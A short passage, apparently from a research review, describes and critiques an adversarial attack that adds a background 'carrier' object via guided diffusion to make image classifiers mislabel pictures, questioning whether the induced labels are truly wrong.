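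The closest recent study of classifiers is an attack described in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026). It uses FLUX to place a second object, the "carrier", in the background of a picture, then steers the denoising with a classifier's gradient until the classifier gives a chosen wrong label. The carrier is meant to protect the main subject. At each step, the program scales the gradient for the whole picture to a fixed size, so the subject changes less when the carrier accounts for a large part of the gradient. The subject still changes somewhat, because the masks that keep the two objects apart don't restrict the attack itself.

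In a blinded human study by Jiang and colleagues, people still saw the original subject as the main content of the successful images. This is a better check than most attacks have had, but it doesn't solve the teddy-bear problem. In one version of the attack, the carrier belongs to the target category, the one the classifier is supposed to name by mistake, so the "wrong" label describes something in the picture. They also found that the images fooled other classifiers more often as the carrier became more like the target category, which would also happen if those classifiers were simply recognising the carrier.
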